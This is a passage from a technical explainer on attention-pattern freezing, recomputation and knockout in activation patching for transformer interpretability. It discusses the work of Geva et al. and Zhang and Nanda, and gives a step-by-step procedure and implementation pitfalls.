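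Defenders of freezing can reply that all patching mixes two inputs. Even with everything recomputed, a patched head writes content from one prompt into a residual stream that otherwise comes from another. The mismatch that freezing adds can at least be measured, since it appears in the interaction term, and the choice of source prompt can reduce it. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish prompts that replace a name and keep the sentence structure from prompts that move the names around. If "Alice" replaces "Mary" in the same position, the old attention weights still fit the new values.

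Prompts of different lengths cause another problem. A pattern recorded on a 65-token prompt has 65 weights in its last row, and an 11-token prompt has no tokens for most of them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used prompts of these lengths with Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt gave one or ten examples of a rule such as ABA, where the third token repeats the first, and then a new case to complete.

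Wessel copied the outputs of selected heads from the ten-example prompt into the one-example prompt, at positions that play the same role in both. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17% to 88%. On a prompt without examples, it rose from 1% to 56%, but Wessel had to leave out one group of heads because they write at the third token of each example.

Freezing can still work when the source and base prompts differ in length. The base run and the patched run share the same tokens, so the base run's patterns always fit. Only copying patterns or whole sets of values from the source prompt requires the two prompts to line up. Even prompts of equal length may not line up, since one extra token near the start of one prompt shifts later tokens by one position, and a frozen weight then falls on the wrong token.

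Freezing can also keep a head inactive when an edit would have activated it. A head with nothing to match in the text often attends mostly to the first token. Suppose a head gives weight 0.97 to the first token, whose value is 0, and 0.03 to a name, whose value is 4, so it contributes 0.12. An edit changes the head's queries so that the weights become 0.10 and 0.90, and it also doubles the name's value to 8. The head would now contribute 7.2, but with the pattern frozen it contributes only 0.24.

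The frozen result is correct for the attention weights the model used on the base prompt, but it would be wrong to conclude that the edit hardly matters. Reversing the direction of patching helps, because freezing keeps the head on when the base is the prompt on which the head is active.

### Objections to recomputing

When an intervention puts a model in a state that no text would produce, later heads compute their attention from that state. Zhang and Nanda observed this in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in two ways, by replacing it with the other name or by adding random noise to its embedding, and then looked at the Name Movers' attention:

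| Run | Attention to the right name | Attention to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts | 0.58 | Low |
| Names swapped | Low | About as high as for the right name on clean prompts |
| Noise added | 0.26 | 0.21 |

After the swap, the Name Movers worked as usual and attended to the name that was now correct, but after the noise they divided their attention between the two names. Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition Heads brought the normalised logit difference (1 is full recovery) back to 1.04 after the swap but only to 0.49 after the noise. The noise also made head 0.10, a Duplicate Token Head that normally helps, look harmful.

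Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping tokens for similar ones of equal length whenever possible. Freezing would not have solved the problem in their experiment, because they patched clean activations into the corrupted run. Freezing the corrupted run's patterns would have kept the Name Movers' attention divided. Freezing protects later heads from unnatural queries only when the researcher ablates a component in a clean run.

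The other objection is that later components can hide a component's role by compensating for its loss, as the backup heads do for the Name Movers. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this manageable because compensation is usually incomplete. If a backup restores 70% of an effect, the remaining 30% is still visible. This argument is weaker for the Name Movers, because the model compensates almost completely for their loss.

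Heimersheim and Nanda compare a component and its backup to an OR gate, where either input is enough to produce the output. Ablating one input in a clean run has no effect. Restoring either input in a corrupted run, where both are missing, restores the output, so testing each in turn reveals both components. A researcher who worries about backup heads can therefore patch in this direction and still recompute everything. A match between a query and a key behaves like an AND gate, which needs both inputs, so ablating either one removes the output but restoring only one does not bring it back.

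Opposite effects can also cancel when everything is recomputed, so a small total effect does not show that a component does little. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied cases where a fast gradient estimate had missed important components. For two of the worst misses among MLP nodes, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effects.

One argument for recomputing attention patterns is that it measures the total effect of changing the model, including compensation. Freezing them also introduces its own bias, since it keeps suppression heads active.

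### Forcing a chosen pattern

An experimenter can also force an attention pattern that no run produced. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) uses attention knockout to trace how models recall facts. The experimenter prevents one token from reading certain others and lets the rest of the computation respond. A knockout makes no other edit and tests whether the model needs a particular connection, whereas a frozen-pattern run measures the effect of a separate edit while attention stays the same.

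Geva and colleagues block a connection by adding minus infinity to its attention score before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the blocked token gets no weight, and the softmax divides the remaining weights by their own sum. If $B$ is the set of blocked tokens, every other token $j$ gets the weight

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{b \in B} A_{ib}}$$

Alternatively, the experimenter can let the softmax run and then set the chosen weights to zero. Nothing rescales the others, so they no longer sum to one. Take a head with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three tokens whose values are 4, 2 and −1, and block the first token:

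| | Weights | Contribution of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Blocked before the softmax | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Zeroed after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4 |

Zeroing after the softmax lowers the output by 2.0, the first token's contribution (0.5 × 4). Blocking before the softmax lowers it by only 1.6, because the head also reads the other two tokens twice as strongly. The methods nearly agree when the blocked token had little weight, and they differ most for a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token. If a head gives the first token 0.98 and two other tokens 0.01 each, blocking the first token before the softmax raises the others to 0.5 each, a factor of 50, which activates a head that was doing almost nothing.

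Blocking a connection before the softmax gives weights that a softmax could produce, but it also changes how strongly the head reads from other tokens. Zeroing the weight after the softmax changes only the chosen connection, but it leaves the head with a total weight below 1, which never happens in normal use. Geva and colleagues say that a method by Mohebbi and colleagues, which sets value vectors to zero, has the same blocking effect as their own. In the example above, zeroing the value vector would give 0.4 and Geva and colleagues' method would give 0.8, so the two are not interchangeable. Running both shows how much of a result comes from the softmax rescaling the remaining weights.

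### What knockout found about factual recall

Geva and colleagues applied knockout to GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used about 1,200 statements for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly completes with "Apple". They blocked attention from the last token to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, in a window of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

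Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The researchers concluded that the last token first collects the relation ("is owned by") and then uses it to fetch the matching fact from the subject.

They also checked whether any attention layer wrote the answer to the last token, meaning that the layer's output, converted to vocabulary scores, ranked the answer first. In GPT-2, this depended strongly on which tokens the last token could read:

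| Tokens the last token could read | Prompts on which an attention layer wrote the answer |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| All except the subject | 30.2% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% |
| The subject and itself | 42.1% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% |
| Only the first token of the prompt | 0% |

So by the time the model retrieves the fact, most of the necessary information about the subject seems to be at the subject's last token.

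Several features of the method limit these results. Information about the subject may already have reached other tokens in earlier layers, which Geva and colleagues call leakage. They blocked a window of layers to reduce it, so the 60% is the joint effect of several layers. Joint effects can exceed the sum of single-layer effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers in the same GPT-2 model, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum.

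Using probability as the output measure may also have made the differences between token positions look larger. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects in this model and patched MLPs, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. Geva and colleagues also blocked connections before the softmax, so blocking the other words made the prompt's last token attend more strongly to the subject.

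These findings date from 2023 and concern models that were already old then. Geva and colleagues also reported that early MLPs contribute most to gathering facts about the subject. In GPT-2, switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share of subject-related words in the subject's representation by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token in models based on Qwen. The GPT-2 result may therefore not apply to newer models.

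### A procedure that reports every effect

Freezing and recomputing attention patterns can each miss some effects, so it is safest to run both and report how the results differ. The three-term split of an attention head's output also extends to a whole network, using four measurements of the output.

Before starting, choose prompt pairs of equal length that differ only in the property under study. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying different tokens, since the choice affects what patching finds. Changing the second mention of the repeated name revealed only one of the three Name Movers at most, while changing the two names in the opening clause revealed all three with almost every technique. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes to the prompt for exploring and a wide range of changes for confirming a hypothesis. Then, for each pair:

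1. Run the source prompt and save the activation to copy.
2. Run the base prompt unmodified. Save the attention patterns and the logit difference, $Y_0$.
3. Patch the activation into the base run and recompute everything after it. Save the new patterns and the logit difference, $Y_P$.
4. Patch again, but force the base run's patterns from the intervened layer on. Save the logit difference, $Y_F$.
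5. Leave out the patch and force the patterns from step 3 into the same layers. Save the logit difference, $Y_A$.

"From the intervened layer on" has to match the intervention. A patch to the residual stream before layer 8 can change the patterns in layer 8, so freezing must start there. A patch to the output of a head in layer 8 cannot affect the other heads in that layer, so freezing can start in layer 9. The four measurements give

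$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y_P - Y_0\\
\text{effect with frozen patterns} &= Y_F - Y_0\\
\text{effect of the patterns alone} &= Y_A - Y_0\\
\text{interaction} &= Y_P - Y_F - Y_A + Y_0
\end{aligned}$$

Reporting all four lets a reader work out the share of the effect that runs through attention under either way of assigning the interaction.

The output measure matters more here than in ordinary patching, because a nonlinear measure creates interaction by itself. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is −4. Changing the values or the patterns alone adds 2 to this difference, and changing both adds 4, so the interaction is zero. In probability, each change alone raises the right answer from 1.8% to 11.9%, a gain of 10.1 points, but both together raise it to 50%, a gain of 48.2 points. The interaction is now 28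 points, which comes entirely from the conversion to probability.

A patch that only damages the model, for example by forcing an unsuitable attention pattern on it, can look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore also advise looking at the logits of both answers separately. For the same reason, it helps to record attention to key tokens as a separate output. If the Name Movers' attention to the right name does not change, a large effect of the patterns must come from somewhere else.

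Positive and negative effects can cancel when averaged over prompt pairs, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair before averaging. But absolute values don't sum the way signed effects do, so the four effects should also be reported as ordinary averages.

Running every step for every component is too expensive in a large model. Kramár and colleagues point out that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. They propose scoring all components with gradients and then patching only the highest-scoring ones. For queries and keys, they rerun the softmax with the replacement and multiply the change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights:

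$$\text{estimated effect} = (A_{\text{patched}} - A)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A}$$

where $M$ is the output measure. This estimates the effect of a head's changed pattern alone, and it avoids the near-zero gradients of saturated attention. For all queries and keys together, the correction costs less than two ordinary runs of the model.

### Two checks

Freezing an unmodified run to its own attention patterns must leave the logits unchanged, apart from rounding error. If they change by more than that, the code has probably saved the patterns at the wrong place, mixed up layers or heads, or used different software for saving and forcing. It helps to measure the rounding error first by running the same prompt twice in the ways the experiment will use. Researchers often run models in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, as Wessel did. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 8 and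 16 are 0.0625 apart, so logits in that range cannot show an effect of 0.02 on a single prompt.

This check also passes when the forcing code never runs. To rule that out, the experimenter can force a uniform pattern, which spreads the weight equally over all the tokens a head can read, and confirm that the output changes. Another warning sign is a total effect that equals the frozen effect to the last digit when the patch should have changed some later head's queries.

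The parts must also sum to the total, but because the interaction is defined above as whatever remains, they will do so even if every forced run is wrong. An informative check needs one more run, which applies the patch and forces the patterns saved in step 3. This run should reproduce $Y_P$. If it does, the interaction is also the difference between the patch's effect under the patched run's patterns and its effect under the base run's patterns. For a single head, the researcher can also compute all three terms from the saved weights and values and compare their sum with the measured change in the head's output.

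### Traps in the implementation

Many libraries speed up attention with kernels that compute a head's output in one operation and never return the weights. Forcing a pattern then requires a slower implementation that computes the weights explicitly. All runs should use the same implementation, because rounding differs between implementations.

Saving the patterns takes a lot of memory, since each head has one weight for every pair of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. At two bytes per weight, its patterns take about 2 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and about 500 gigabytes for 16,000. Instead of saving them, the experimenter can run the base and patched versions side by side in one batch and copy each layer's patterns across as the model computes them.

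When a steered and an unsteered model each generate text token by token, their texts soon differ, and attention patterns from one text don't fit the other. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by running an unsteered pass over the steered model's text so far before every new token. The frozen patterns then show where an unsteered model would attend when reading the steered model's text, which differs from where it would attend in its own answer. This method takes two passes per token. Software usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time, so each pass needs its own store. Otherwise the unsteered pass would use keys that steering has already changed.

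Using a fixed text avoids some of this work. To find the components that matter for steering, Cheng and colleagues fed the model a complete steered answer and compared the steered and unsteered predictions at each position where the predicted next token differed. This gives a continuous measure for each of those tokens, but it doesn't show how an early change in wording affects the rest of an answer.

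Normalisation can also change a frozen-pattern result, because it divides each token's vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Suppose a token's vector has length 5 and an edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 12 that the head ignores. The new length is 13, so the head receives the original content at 5/13 (about 38%) of its former strength, even though its attention weights are the same. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues' formula for a steered head rescales the original content and the steering vector by separate factors at each token.

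The main runs should leave normalisation free, so that the total effect describes the real model. Repeating the frozen run with the normalisation divisors also held at their base values then separates changes in content from changes in scale. Researchers should report which version they used, which layers they froze, which run supplied the patterns and the direction of patching.

### Matching the convention to the question

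| Question | Convention | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the output if this component changes? | Recompute everything | Backup components can hide a role |
| What does this component add to the answer by itself? | Hold everything downstream at base-run values | Misses every effect through later heads and MLPs |
| How much does the information stored at a token matter, given where the model already looks? | Freeze patterns at the base run's and patch the values | The source prompt must line up with the base prompt |
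| Does this component steer where later heads attend? | Patch the paths into queries and keys with patterns recomputed, or insert the patched run's patterns alone | Frozen patterns would give zero for these paths |
| Does the model need to read from a particular token? | Attention knockout, before and after the softmax | Information may have moved to other tokens earlier |
| How much self-repair runs through attention? | Ablate with patterns recomputed and again with them frozen | Freezing also keeps suppressing heads active |
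| Does a learned direction rely on attention that the whole state would not trigger? | Patch the direction and the whole state, each with patterns recomputed and frozen | A frozen effect can still exceed what the network does by itself |
| Will a steering vector work in use? | Recompute everything, and freeze only to explain the result | Test other abilities as well as the target behaviour |
| Which features influence one another on this prompt? | Attribution graph with frozen patterns, plus an analysis of the attention scores | The graph alone doesn't explain why heads attend where they do |
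| Does an activation from a prompt of another length carry over? | Copy head outputs at matching positions and recompute everything | Some positions may have no counterpart |
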